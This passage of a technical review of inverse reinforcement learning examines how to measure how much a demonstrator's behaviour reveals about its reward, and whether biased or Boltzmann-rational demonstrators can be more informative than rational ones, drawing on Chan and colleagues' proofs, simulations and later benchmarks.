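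The main difficulty is computing P(ξ), the overall probability of a trajectory, which is now an average over infinitely many rewards. The standard solution is *nested Monte Carlo*. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the observer draws N rewards from its current beliefs and simulates trajectories from the policy for each. The observer estimates P(ξ) by averaging P(ξ | θ) over the N rewards, then averages log P(ξ | θ) − log P(ξ) over all the simulated trajectories.

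This estimate is biased. *Prediction-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Design of Physical Experiments Informed by Computer Models* (2026) explains that the logarithm curves downwards, so the log of a noisy average is too low on average. Suppose the estimate of P(ξ) is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Its mean is the correct 0.2, but the mean of its base-2 logarithm is −2.53 instead of −2.32. Subtracting this lower number makes the estimate of the information too high.

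That happens if the observer estimates P(ξ) from freshly drawn rewards. The version above reuses the same N rewards, including the one that produced the trajectory. Because that reward tends to fit its own trajectory well, the estimate of P(ξ) is too high and the estimate of the information is too low. The information estimate cannot exceed log N, which is about 10 bits for a thousand sampled rewards, even if the demonstrator reveals 20 bits.

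More samples reduce the bias but require much more computation. *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains* (2018) finds that reaching an error of size ε takes a number of simulated trajectories proportional to ε⁻², each with a number of fresh parameter samples proportional to ε⁻¹. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about a thousand times as many likelihood calculations.

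An observer who wants the posterior itself can use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. Ramachandran and Amir used it in their original method, which solves a planning problem for each reward the walk proposes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a faster method, ValueWalk, which proposes action values and computes the reward from them. This is easier because, by the Bellman equation, the reward is the action's value minus the discounted value of what follows.

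A walk that stops too early can miss some of the plausible rewards. Even a long walk produces only samples, which the observer must smooth to estimate the density at θ*. Smoothing flattens narrow peaks, which tends to raise the log loss.

### Variational posteriors

Variational methods replace sampling with optimization. The researcher chooses a family of simple distributions, and the algorithm searches it for the best approximation to the posterior. The expected log loss of any approximation exceeds H(θ | ξ) by the average divergence between the posterior and the approximation, so H(θ) minus that loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) gives a short proof of this result, the Barber–Agakov bound. On average, a poor approximation can therefore understate how informative a demonstrator is but cannot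 overstate it.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network to output a normal distribution over the optimal action values. The training balances two aims: making the demonstrator's actions probable, and keeping the implied distribution over rewards close to the prior. The method, QVIRL, makes several approximations:

- The true posterior need not be normal.
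- The value of the next state is a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several normal variables is not normal. The method replaces it with a normal distribution of approximately the right mean and variance.
- The Boltzmann choice probabilities, averaged over uncertain action values, have no exact formula.
- In continuous environments, the researcher must choose how much weight to give the prior, which Bayes' rule would otherwise fix.

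In 100 random eight-by-eight grids, with five demonstrations of five steps in each, QVIRL had a log loss of 2.437, almost the same as the 2.432 for 5,000 samples from ValueWalk. AVRIL, an earlier variational method, had a log loss of 7.568. AVRIL is overconfident because it ties its distribution over rewards to a single estimate of the action values. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states, compared with 90% for QVIRL.

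QVIRL and ValueWalk may have found different posteriors even though their log losses are nearly equal. QVIRL's predicted action probabilities differed from ValueWalk's by 0.207 on a scale from 0 to 1, not much less than AVRIL's, which differed by 0.250. ValueWalk's log loss also comes from smoothed samples, so the exact posterior may have a lower log loss than either method.

Some variational methods do not start from a planner. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) measure how far a candidate reward falls short of making the demonstrator's returns look better than a learned policy's, and treat rewards with smaller shortfalls as exponentially more likely. The log loss of such a posterior is not tied to any particular planner's informativeness.

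### Scoring a single estimate

Many methods return one reward instead of a posterior. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues note that this includes most work that has scaled inverse reinforcement learning to real-world tasks, such as route planning in Google Maps. Log loss is not a useful score for these single-reward estimates. Treating such an estimate as a posterior gives one reward a probability of 1 and all others 0, so the loss is infinite whenever the estimate is wrong, and so is any average that includes a wrong estimate.

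Chan and colleagues face this problem when they apply a method that approximates the reward that makes the observed driving most probable, so they use two substitutes. *Cosine similarity* measures the angle between the true and estimated reward parameters and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The *normalized return* is the true reward a car collects when it plans with the estimated reward, scaled so that the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0.

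Cosine similarity ignores the overall scale of the reward, which does not affect what is optimal. But it can be misleading about how the observer will behave. If the true reward in the one-cell grid is (2, 1), the estimate (1, 2) has a similarity of 0.8, although an observer using it would go to the wrong cell. The estimate (4, 0), with which the observer would go to the right cell, has a similarity of 0.89. The return distinguishes these two estimates, but it is equally high for every estimate that ranks the cells correctly.

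Cosine similarity and return can rank demonstrators differently. In the driving task, the three-step driver led to a cosine similarity of 0.999 and a return of 0.939, while the five-step driver led to a cosine similarity of 0.940 and a return of 0.981. Like cosine similarity, log loss favours the three-step driver. All these scores may be overly favourable, because Chan and colleagues started the search for the best-fitting reward at the true reward.

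When the demonstrator is a real person, nobody knows θ*, so none of these measures can be computed. A researcher can still apply log loss to the observer's predictions of unseen actions. This also works when the observer has only a single estimate of the reward, because a Boltzmann planner can turn that estimate into a probability for every action. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues do this with artificial demonstrators on the video game Pong. IQ-Learn, which estimates a single set of action values, scored 20.0 points and QVIRL scored 19.7, but their log losses on unseen actions were 12.43 and 2.09 respectively. This test measures how well the observer knows the policy, so it cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same policy.

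## Can a demonstrator who earns less reveal more?

The demonstrator that earns the highest possible return is not always the one that reveals the most about its reward. Chan and colleagues write this as

argmax_d E_θ[ V_θ(d(θ)) ] ≠ argmax_d I(θ; d(θ))

where V_θ(d(θ)) is the return that the policy d(θ) earns when the reward parameter is θ. On the left are the planners with the highest return, averaged over the prior. On the right are the most informative planners.

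Chan and colleagues credit the inequality to two earlier papers. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) distinguishes motion that makes a robot's goal clear from motion that people expect, and finds that the two often conflict. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues point out that a person may accept less reward from an action to tell a robot more. Chan and colleagues prove how large the difference can be, even for a demonstrator who isn't trying to inform anyone.

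As written, the inequality is easy to satisfy, because mutual information depends on which rewards share a policy, not on whether the policy suits the reward. In the one-cell grid with rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2), a demonstrator that always steps to the worse cell earns the lowest return, but it reveals the full bit, just like one that always steps to the better cell. The two sets of planners therefore differ even here, where a rational demonstrator reveals everything. Return and informativeness conflict only if the sets have no planner in common, so that every demonstrator with the highest return reveals less than some demonstrator who earns less.

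### One best action under every reward

To prove that such conflicts exist, Chan and colleagues construct an environment where the same action, a*, is best in every state. The demonstrator earns θ for taking a* and 0 for taking any other action. The parameter θ is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to |A|^|S|, the number of deterministic policies.

Because θ is always positive, taking a* in every state is the only optimal policy. The rational planner returns this policy for every θ, so the policy has zero entropy and carries 0 bits of information about θ.

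Now list all the deterministic policies in any order, and let a second planner return the first policy when θ = 1, the second when θ = 2, and so on. No two rewards share a policy. An observer who knows the list can look up θ, so H(θ | d(θ)) = 0 and

I(θ; d(θ)) = log |Θ| = |S| log |A|

This is the upper bound for any deterministic planner.

With two states and two actions, there are four policies, and the second planner reveals 2 bits. Its return depends on the order of the list. Suppose the demonstrator spends half its time in each state, regardless of its actions. If it takes a* in both states when θ = 4, in one state when θ is 2 or 3, and in neither when θ = 1, it earns 65% of the rational demonstrator's return. If we swap the policies for θ = 1 and θ = 4, it earns only 35% but still reveals 2 bits.

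Chan and colleagues call this planner an "artificial, contrived kind of irrationality". It works like a code, and a demonstrator would have no reason to follow it except to send a message. The proof shows that some planner reaches the upper bound, but it does not cover the mistakes that people usually make.

### Boltzmann-rational choice

The next result is about the Boltzmann-rational planner, which researchers often use. It extends the two-action example to any number of rewards. Action 1 gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to |Θ|, and action 2 gives 0. The rational demonstrator still reveals nothing. The Boltzmann-rational one takes action 1 more often when θ is larger, so each reward produces a different policy, and the policy carries log |Θ| bits about the reward. With 1,024 equally likely rewards, that is 10 bits, compared with none for the rational demonstrator, and the difference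 grows without limit as |Θ| increases.

The partitions that Skalse and colleagues derive imply that a Boltzmann-rational policy is at least as informative as a rational one in other environments too. If the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator uses the optimal action values, its most probable actions in each state are the optimal ones. An observer who knows its policy can therefore work out what a rational demonstrator would do, if that demonstrator breaks ties by a fixed rule.

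In Chan and colleagues' version of the planner, the action values include the effect of later mistakes, so the most probable action may not be optimal. The conclusion still holds, though neither paper gives the argument. The logarithms of the choice probabilities give the action values up to a constant in each state. Putting these values into the planner's version of the Bellman equation gives the average reward of each action, up to a term of the form γh(s′) − h(s). This term never changes which policies are optimal, so the observer can work out the rational policy.

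The disguise also limits what a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator can reveal. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that the policy of a closely related planner, the entropy-regularized one, never determines the reward more precisely than the disguise allows. In the two-action example, the policy carries all log |Θ| bits only because the observer already knows that action 2 gives 0. In the one-cell grid, where both rewards are unknown, it carries fewer than log |Θ| bits.

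In the two-action example and the environment with a single best action, all the possible rewards are multiples of one another. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that rescaling a reward does not change optimal behaviour, which is why the rational demonstrator reveals nothing. For the same reason, an observer who wants to maximize the same reward should act the same way whatever θ is, so the extra bits would not help it. The observer must also know β to get those bits, because the Boltzmann-rational policy depends only on the product βθ. A demonstrator with β = 1 and θ = 2 behaves exactly like one with β = 2 and θ = 1.

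### When the transition probabilities change

Chan and colleagues also construct a case where the observer does need θ. There are two states, s₁ and s₂, and two actions. Entering s₁ gives a reward of θ, a whole number from 1 to |Θ|. Entering s₂ gives a reward of 0 if the agent got there by action 1 and −1 if it got there by action 2.

While the observer watches, action 1 always leads to s₁ and action 2 always leads to s₂. A rational demonstrator always takes action 1, because it gives reward θ instead of −1, so its choices reveal nothing about θ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(θ+1))). This probability is different for every θ, so the demonstrator's policy carries log |Θ| bits of information about θ.

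The observer must then act in |Θ| new environments, numbered i = 1, 2, …, |Θ|. In environment i, action 1 always leads to s₂ and pays 0. Action 2 leads to s₁ with probability 2/(2i + 1) and otherwise to s₂, so on average it pays

[ 2θ − (2i − 1) ] / (2i + 1)

This is positive if θ is at least i and negative if θ is smaller. With four possible rewards, the best actions are:

| Environment | Chance that action 2 leads to s₁ | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 | θ = 4 |
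|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i = 1 | 2/3 | action 2 | action 2 | action 2 | action 2 |
| i = 2 | 2/5 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 | action 2 |
| i = 3 | 2/7 | action 1 | action 1 | action 2 | action 2 |
| i = 4 | 2/9 | action 1 | action 1 | action 1 | action 2 |

The best actions for any two values of θ differ in at least one environment. To act optimally in all four, the observer must therefore know θ exactly, which takes 2 bits. In general it takes log |Θ| bits.

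This standard is demanding. In any one of the new environments, the observer only needs to know whether θ is at least i, which takes at most 1 bit. If θ is i or i − 1, choosing the wrong action lowers the reward by only 1/(2i + 1) per step.

The observer also has to know in advance that entering s₁ gives the same reward whichever action leads there. Action 2 never led to s₁ while the observer was watching, so the demonstrator's behaviour could not show the reward for entering s₁ that way. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general when rewards can depend freely on the next state. A reward function that fits the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in one environment can then give an action any average reward in another where that action's transition probabilities are different.

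The observer would also learn θ from a rational demonstrator if it could watch that demonstrator in the new environments. In environment i, the demonstrator's choice shows whether θ is at least i. If the observer picks the environments well, it can halve the number of candidates each time and identify one of eight rewards in three environments. Cao and colleagues prove a related result for entropy-regularized demonstrators: watching them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant. Watching a demonstrator in more environments can therefore identify the reward, as making the demonstrator less rational does in Chan and colleagues' proof.

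### When the conflict disappears

In all three of Chan and colleagues' constructions, every reward has the same single optimal policy. In the opposite case, where no two rewards share an optimal policy, a rational demonstrator earns and reveals as much as possible. For example, in the one-cell grid with rewards (2, 1) and (1, 2), one step by a rational demonstrator reveals the full bit, while one step by a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1, who earns less, reveals only 0.16 bits.

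Ties between actions matter in the many environments between these extremes. If two actions are tied for best in some state, the demonstrator can choose between them with any probability without earning less. It therefore has infinitely many optimal policies, and can use a different one for each reward that has such a tie.

For a finite Θ, return and informativeness conflict if and only if two rewards have the same policy as their *only* optimal policy. Chan and colleagues do not state this condition, but it follows from their definitions. When two rewards meet it, every rational planner must output the same policy for both, although a planner that gave up some return could separate them. Otherwise, a rational planner can separate all the rewards by outputting the only optimal policy for each reward that has just one, and an unused optimal policy for each of the others.

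The one-cell grid with 25 pairs has both kinds of reward. Stepping up is the only optimal policy for ten pairs and stepping down for another ten, so return and informativeness conflict for these twenty. For the other five pairs the cells are equal, so any mixture of up and down is optimal. A rational demonstrator that tosses a fair coin for these five pairs reveals 1.52 bits. If it steps up with a different probability for each of the five, it reveals 1.99 bits and earns the same return.

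A rational demonstrator can even reveal more than a Boltzmann-rational one if the way it breaks ties depends on the reward. Suppose the observer knows that the two cells have the same value, but not whether that value is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator steps up half the time whatever the value is, so its policy reveals 0 bits. A rational demonstrator could step up with probability 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the value, and its policy would reveal all 2.32 bits without losing any reward. But it would have to do this deliberately, or have a habit that happens to vary with the reward.

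Ties between actions can also hide information. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves this using a demonstrator that always takes the same action. This is optimal if only that action is rewarded, and also if all actions are rewarded equally. An observer cannot tell these two reward functions apart, however long it watches, so its estimate must stay wrong by a fixed amount for at least one of them. A high return therefore doesn't guarantee that the observer can learn the reward. If all actions are rewarded equally, however, the demonstrator could have varied its actions to show this without losing any reward.

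Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained demonstrators to use ties in this way. Their demonstrators maximized return plus a weighted measure of how much each action revealed about the goal, where a positive weight rewarded revealing the goal and a negative weight rewarded hiding it. In a five-by-five grid, the goal was in either the top left or the top right corner. Demonstrators with a positive weight moved sideways first, which revealed the goal immediately, while those with a negative weight moved up first and turned only when they had to. Both took a shortest route, but an observer that had to infer the goal and reach it took about 30% longer when the demonstrator hid it.

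In another game, the demonstrator needed a key to open the door to its goal. Keys that opened only one door were on the shortest routes, while a master key that opened both was on a longer one. Demonstrators with a positive weight took the shortest route, which revealed the goal without any loss of reward. With a negative weight, the demonstrator learned in about half of the training runs to hide its goal by taking the longer route to the master key, which reduced its reward.

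### How little the demonstrator has to give up

If the observer learns the whole policy exactly, even a genuine conflict costs the demonstrator almost nothing. Take the two-action example with rewards from 1 to |Θ|, where the rational demonstrator reveals nothing. Suppose the demonstrator instead takes action 1 with probability

1 − εθ/|Θ|

for some small ε above zero. This probability is different for every θ, so the policy carries all log |Θ| bits. The demonstrator earns θ(1 − εθ/|Θ|) per step on average, compared with θ for the rational demonstrator. Its relative loss is εθ/|Θ|, which is at most ε. With 1,000 equally likely rewards and ε = 0.001, it reveals all 9.97 bits and still earns at least 99.9% of the maximum.

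The same approach works in any environment with a finite Θ, because small changes in a policy's probabilities cause only small changes in its return. The demonstrator can add a different small chance of a worse action for each reward and keep its loss as small as it likes. In the two-action example, informativeness jumps from 0 to log |Θ| as soon as the demonstrator accepts any loss, rather than rising gradually as it gives up more return.

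Chan and colleagues' Boltzmann-rational demonstrator illustrates this argument, although they do not make it themselves. With β = 10, the demonstrator takes the worse action at most 0.0045% of the time, but its policy still carries all log |Θ| bits. Their proofs therefore show that return and informativeness can conflict, but not that a demonstrator must earn noticeably less to reveal more.

### With a finite amount of data

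The conflict matters only when the observer sees a finite number of actions, because rare deviations then reveal little. Suppose the two-action example has two equally likely rewards and ε is 1%. The demonstrator takes the worse action 0.5% of the time if θ = 1 and 1% of the time if θ = 2. One action carries about 0.0006 bits, so the observer needs at least 1,600 actions to gain 1 bit. If ε is ten times smaller, the observer needs at least 16,000 actions, and the demonstrator takes the worse action about as many times in total as with the larger ε.

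Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators that weakens in a similar way. Their observer knows the sum of the actions' rewards and estimates the reward from how often the demonstrator takes each action. Its error bound contains the factor 1/(βκ), where κ is the frequency of the rarest action. As β grows and the demonstrator becomes nearly rational, κ shrinks exponentially, so the bound becomes much looser.

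With little data, which demonstrator is most informative also depends on what the observer already believes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies an observer that asks people which of two items they prefer. Each person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β, and the observer's belief about the difference in reward between the two items follows a normal distribution.

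If the observer has no idea which item is better, or its belief is very broad, a person with a high β is the most informative because their answer is likely to be right. If the observer is already fairly sure which item is better, a person with a lower β can be more informative, because how often they make mistakes shows how much better that item is. In the two-action example, the observer knows from the start that action 1 is better, and a single action is most informative at a β of about 1.6.

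Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated people, whose β ranged from 0 to 4, and 100 comparisons in each run. Always asking the most rational person gave a higher log loss than choosing the person with the lowest expected log loss for each comparison. The best β started high and fell as the observer learned more. Comparisons are simpler than demonstrations because each answer is a single choice. The observer also knew every person's β exactly.

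*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that watching several sub-optimal demonstrators alongside an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. The optimal demonstrator shows which policy is best, and the others help rule out other rewards that would make that policy optimal.

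## How large is the effect in simulations?

Chan and colleagues designed the environments in their proofs so that a rational demonstrator would reveal nothing. To see whether bias also helps in environments that nobody chose for that purpose, they simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of bias and measured the observer's log loss. The observer knew the kind of bias and its exact strength. (With a wrong model of the demonstrator, it can end up worse off than with its prior alone.)

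The experiments use simulations because people have several biases at once, and a researcher cannot give them just one. A real person's reward function is also unknown, and asking people to state it would not help, since the same biases may distort their answers.

### Building a biased demonstrator

A rational planner can find the value of each state by *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman equation as an update, over and over, until the values stop changing:

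V(s) ← max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this update. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues had already built several biased demonstrators this way in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), but Chan and colleagues' framework covers more parts of the equation and gives every bias an adjustable strength.

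| Part changed | Bias | Effect on the demonstrator | Rational when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Boltzmann | Chooses better actions more often, but not always | β → ∞ |
| Transitions | Illusion of control | Misjudges how reliably its actions work | n = 1 |
| Transitions | Optimism or pessimism | Thinks good (or bad) outcomes likelier than they are | ω = 0 |
| Reward | Prospect | Undervalues large amounts and weights losses by a factor c | never |
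| Sum | Extremal | Cares about the best moment, not the total | never |
| Discount | Myopic discount | Uses too low a γ | γ is the true value |
| Discount | Myopic value iteration | Looks only h steps ahead | h → ∞ |
| Discount | Hyperbolic | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future little | k → 0, with no discounting |

For the illusion of control, the demonstrator raises each transition probability to the power n and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

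P_n(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σ_s″ P(s″ | s, a)ⁿ

On the slippery ice, a step goes in the chosen direction 80% of the time. A demonstrator with n = 2 has an illusion of control and believes this happens 97% of the time. With n = 0.1 it believes this happens only 38% of the time, so values of n below 1 make the demonstrator underestimate its control.

An optimistic demonstrator gives more weight to outcomes that it values more:

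P_ω(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) exp( ω [ r_θ(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ] )

At ω = 3.16, each extra point of value multiplies the odds the demonstrator assigns to an outcome by about 24. If two outcomes are actually equally likely and one is worth a point more, the demonstrator gives the better one a 96% probability. A negative ω makes the demonstrator pessimistic.

Myopia comes in two forms. In the first, the demonstrator uses a smaller γ. With a γ of 0.5 instead of 0.99, a reward five steps away counts for 3% of its value instead of 95%. In the second, the demonstrator applies the update only h times, so rewards more than h steps away do not count.

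### Random problems

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. Each action leads to one of two states, with random probabilities. Three states give a reward when the demonstrator leaves them. Each reward has four possible values, so there are 64 possible reward parameters and the observer starts with 6 bits of uncertainty. The discount factor is 0.99. For every reward parameter and every starting state without a reward, Chan and colleagues simulated ten trajectories, with lengths of 3, 15 and 30 steps, and the observer computed its posterior exactly.

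Every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than the rational demonstrator, if the observer had enough data. The advantage grew with trajectory length. At 30 steps, optimism with ω = 3.16 did best, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann choice with β = 10.

In the runner-up, the demonstrator that helped the observer greatly underestimated how reliably its actions work. At n = 0.1, it treats an action that leads to one state 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time as if the split were 55 to 45. The result therefore does not suggest that people's illusion of control is useful.

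Some of the improvement probably comes from information about the overall scale of the reward, which affects optimistic and Boltzmann-rational policies but not rational ones. If the four possible values were 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, 21 of the 64 reward parameters would fall into groups of three that differ only in scale, and a rational demonstrator could reveal at most 5.48 of the 6 bits. Scale cannot explain all of the improvement, though, because a demonstrator with a distorted sense of control also ignores scale and still revealed more than a rational one.

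The prospect demonstrator may have failed because it is the closest to rational. It replaces a gain of r with log(1 + r) and a loss of r with −c log(1 + r), then plans perfectly for these distorted rewards. Its policy is therefore always the best for some reward function, though not for its own.

The comparison favours the biased demonstrators because Chan and colleagues tried many strengths of each bias and included only the best one in their statistical test. With about 90,000 trajectories for each demonstrator in the test, luck in the trajectories can hardly explain the advantage, but a different set of random problems might favour different strengths. People also do not choose how biased they are, and many settings, especially the extreme ones, raised the log loss. The experiment shows that almost every bias helps at some strength, but it does not show that a biased person is usually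 more informative.

The significance test adds little. Chan and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, a test of whether average log loss differs between planners by more than chance would produce, and report F(8, 806372) = 6102.93 with p < 0.001. In follow-up comparisons, every biased demonstrator except the prospect one beat the rational demonstrator. The second number in brackets shows that they counted every simulated trajectory as a separate observation. Nine planners, 20 problems, 64 reward parameters, seven starting states and ten repetitions make 806,400 trajectories, and subtracting the 28 averages that the analysis estimates leaves 806,372. With enough computing time, even a trivial difference would pass such a test. If they had treated the 20 problems as the sample, the second number would have been 152. The error bars in the paper's graphs are a better guide, because Chan and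 colleagues computed them by resampling the problems.

The F value implies that the choice of planner accounts for about 5.7% of the variation in log loss that remains after allowing for differences between problems. Most of the rest is chance variation in individual trajectories, so the average gain could still be useful. Chan and colleagues do not report how much return the biased demonstrators lost in exchange for the extra information.

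### Why myopia can separate rewards

The results were similar in the five-by-five grid of ice, holes and two rewards, where Chan and colleagues could inspect the policies to see why. In one example, the larger reward is worth 4 and the demonstrator must go around a hole to reach it. The smaller reward is worth either 0 or 1. A rational demonstrator makes the detour in both cases, so watching it does not reveal the smaller reward's value. A myopic demonstrator that plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if that reward is worth 1.

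The mechanism is easier to check in a corridor without slipping. The demonstrator starts between two reward cells, one two steps to the left and the other five steps to the right, and returns to the start whenever it enters either. The far cell is worth 4, and the near one is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. With γ = 0.99, going right repeatedly earns a return of about 78, while going left earns at most 50. A rational demonstrator therefore always goes right, and its trajectories carry 0 bits. A demonstrator that looks only three steps ahead cannot see the far cell from the start. It goes left if the near cell is worth 1 and has no preference if it is worth 0. Unless it breaks ties by going left, it soon reveals the full bit.

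The same myopia can also hide information. Suppose the near cell is known to be worth 1 and the far cell is worth either 1 or 4. The rational demonstrator goes left in the first case and right in the second, so its first step reveals the far cell's value. The myopic demonstrator goes left in both cases, so the observer learns nothing from its step. Myopia makes a demonstrator's choices depend more on nearby rewards and less on distant ones, so whether it helps depends on which rewards the observer is unsure about.

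Other biases distinguish rewards in different ways. In some cells next to a hole, a rational demonstrator steps away from the hole whether the rewards are (4, 1) or (1, 4), because slipping in would lose it 10 points. An optimistic demonstrator with ω = 3.16 disregards the danger and heads for the larger reward, so it moves up in one case and down in the other. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 100 behaves differently under (1, 1) and (4, 4), because it makes fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger.

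### The driving task

The third experiment replaces the grid with continuous motion. A simulated car with a target speed of 1.2 has to merge into the right-hand lane, where two other cars travel at a constant speed of 0.8. Its reward is a weighted sum of penalties for departing from the target speed, straying from the lanes and coming too close to other cars. The observer knows every weight except the one on speed, which is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4.

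Exact planning is not feasible here. The driver instead plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again, and Chan and colleagues vary the number of steps:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss (nats) | Information (bits) | Cosine similarity | Normalized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.81 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.006 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

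The seven-step driver merged between the other two cars whatever the weight on speed. The three-step and five-step drivers did the same when the weight was low, but when it was high enough they went off the road to overtake the car in front. The log losses suggest that the three-step driver overtook at weights of 2 and 4, and the five-step driver only at 4.

The apparently large gap between one bit, out of a possible two, and almost nothing depends on how much noise Chan and colleagues put into their invented observation model, because the seven-step driver's four trajectories were similar but not identical. If two equally likely rewards lead to trajectories that differ by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, watching one gives about 0.002 bits. With noise fifty times smaller, the same trajectories would give at least 0.94 bits. An observer with precise measurements might therefore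 have learned as much from the seven-step driver as from the others.

The last two columns come from the method that returns a single reward estimate. Chan and colleagues ran it only with a speed weight of 1, so each figure describes one case. The similarity of 0.999 for the three-step driver may be partly due to starting each search at the true reward, although the search for the seven-step driver also started there and ended with a similarity of 0.350.

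Chan and colleagues attribute these figures, too, to the more varied behaviour of myopic drivers. That explanation is doubtful if the three-step driver overtook only at weights of 2 and 4, because all three drivers would then have merged at a weight of 1. The search may instead have worked better on trajectories from shorter plans.

The three-step driver gave the best estimate of the reward but not the highest return. With only one case per driver, though, the gap between returns of 0.939 and 0.981 may mean little. Even the poor estimate from the seven-step driver led to a normalized return of 0.856.

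The driver that Chan and colleagues call "rational" is also only the least myopic of the three, not a fully rational one. It plans seven steps ahead, which is 0.7 seconds if each planning step is one simulation step of 0.1 seconds. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway with planning depths of 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The two simulators' units may not be comparable, but the "rational" driver could well be more short-sighted than a person.

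Myopia is a realistic assumption about people. Kim and colleagues compared a standard method, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, with one that mixes several limited planning depths according to the situation. On episodes held back from training, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 62.9% to 71.8% on the highway, and from 54.9% to 64.7% for 52 people guiding a simulated pedestrian across a street. The mixed model is also more flexible in other respects, so limited foresight may not explain all of the improvement. The study did not test whether people with shorter foresight reveal more about their rewards.

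A mathematical analysis of drivers that keep replanning gives no general reason to expect shorter plans to be more informative. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies the case where the state changes linearly and the costs are quadratic. The action is then a linear function of the state plus a constant. With n state variables and m controls, m(n + 1) numbers describe the whole policy, so the observer can identify at most that many unknown parameters, however far ahead the demonstrator plans.

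The numerical example from Jin and colleagues has two state variables, one control and no constant term, so the policy has two numbers while the unknown cost matrix has three. The inferred costs were still wrong after eight exact observations, and more observations would not have helped. Jin and colleagues did not compare how informative different planning horizons are. But in their setting the action changes smoothly with the costs, whereas in the driving task the advantage of myopia came from a sudden switch between merging and overtaking.

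### Replications and later evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated or contradicted Chan and colleagues' comparison of biased and rational demonstrators under a correct model. The nearest evidence comes from the benchmark that Shah and colleagues introduced in 2019, which uses randomly generated 14-by-14 grids with seven rewards. The observer plans with the reward it has inferred, and its score is the return it earns as a percentage of the maximum. One of their methods trains a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then uses the network to infer the rewards in 1,000 others.

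That method scored 86.9% with an optimal demonstrator and 81.0% with a myopic one. It did better with two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, scoring 91.1% with a "naive" one, which does not foresee that a nearby reward will tempt it, and 91.8% with a "sophisticated" one, which takes a longer route to avoid the temptation. As in Chan and colleagues' results, some biased demonstrators led to better results than the optimal one, though here the myopic one did not.

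These differences may reflect how well the network imitates each planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact model of the optimal demonstrator, the score rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. The network's error was therefore larger than the spread between the four demonstrators. An optimal demonstrator also leaves little room for improvement on this measure, since an observer that knows where the best reward is can go there and stay.

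*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reran the benchmark with a network that learns to infer reward directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. The network scored close to the maximum with all six types of demonstrator, with or without added Boltzmann noise. When all the scores are this high, the benchmark cannot show whether a biased demonstrator reveals more than an optimal one. The results do suggest that none of these biases destroys much of the information the observer needs to earn a high return.

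The same paper includes experiments with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a goal. In one condition, the demonstrator reached towards a point displaced from the goal by a fixed rule. In another, it reached towards the goal but often took a random action instead. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their method did substantially better with the consistent errors, even when the arm went to the mirror image of the goal. As with the demonstrator that always steps to the worse cell, consistent errors still identify the goal, while random actions make goals harder to tell apart. But a demonstrator that reaches for the goal itself also identifies it, so the bias added no information.

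*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* gives a theoretical condition under which adding another demonstrator to a group of imperfect ones is sure to rule out some of the remaining reward functions. The new demonstrator must spend some of its time on actions that the others never took in those states, and the known limit on its loss of return must be small enough. For example, if the others covered 20 state-action pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time outside them, a limit below 0.005 is sufficient, on a scale where the rewards of all pairs add up to 1. The result does not show whether a single imperfect demonstrator would reveal more than a single rational one.

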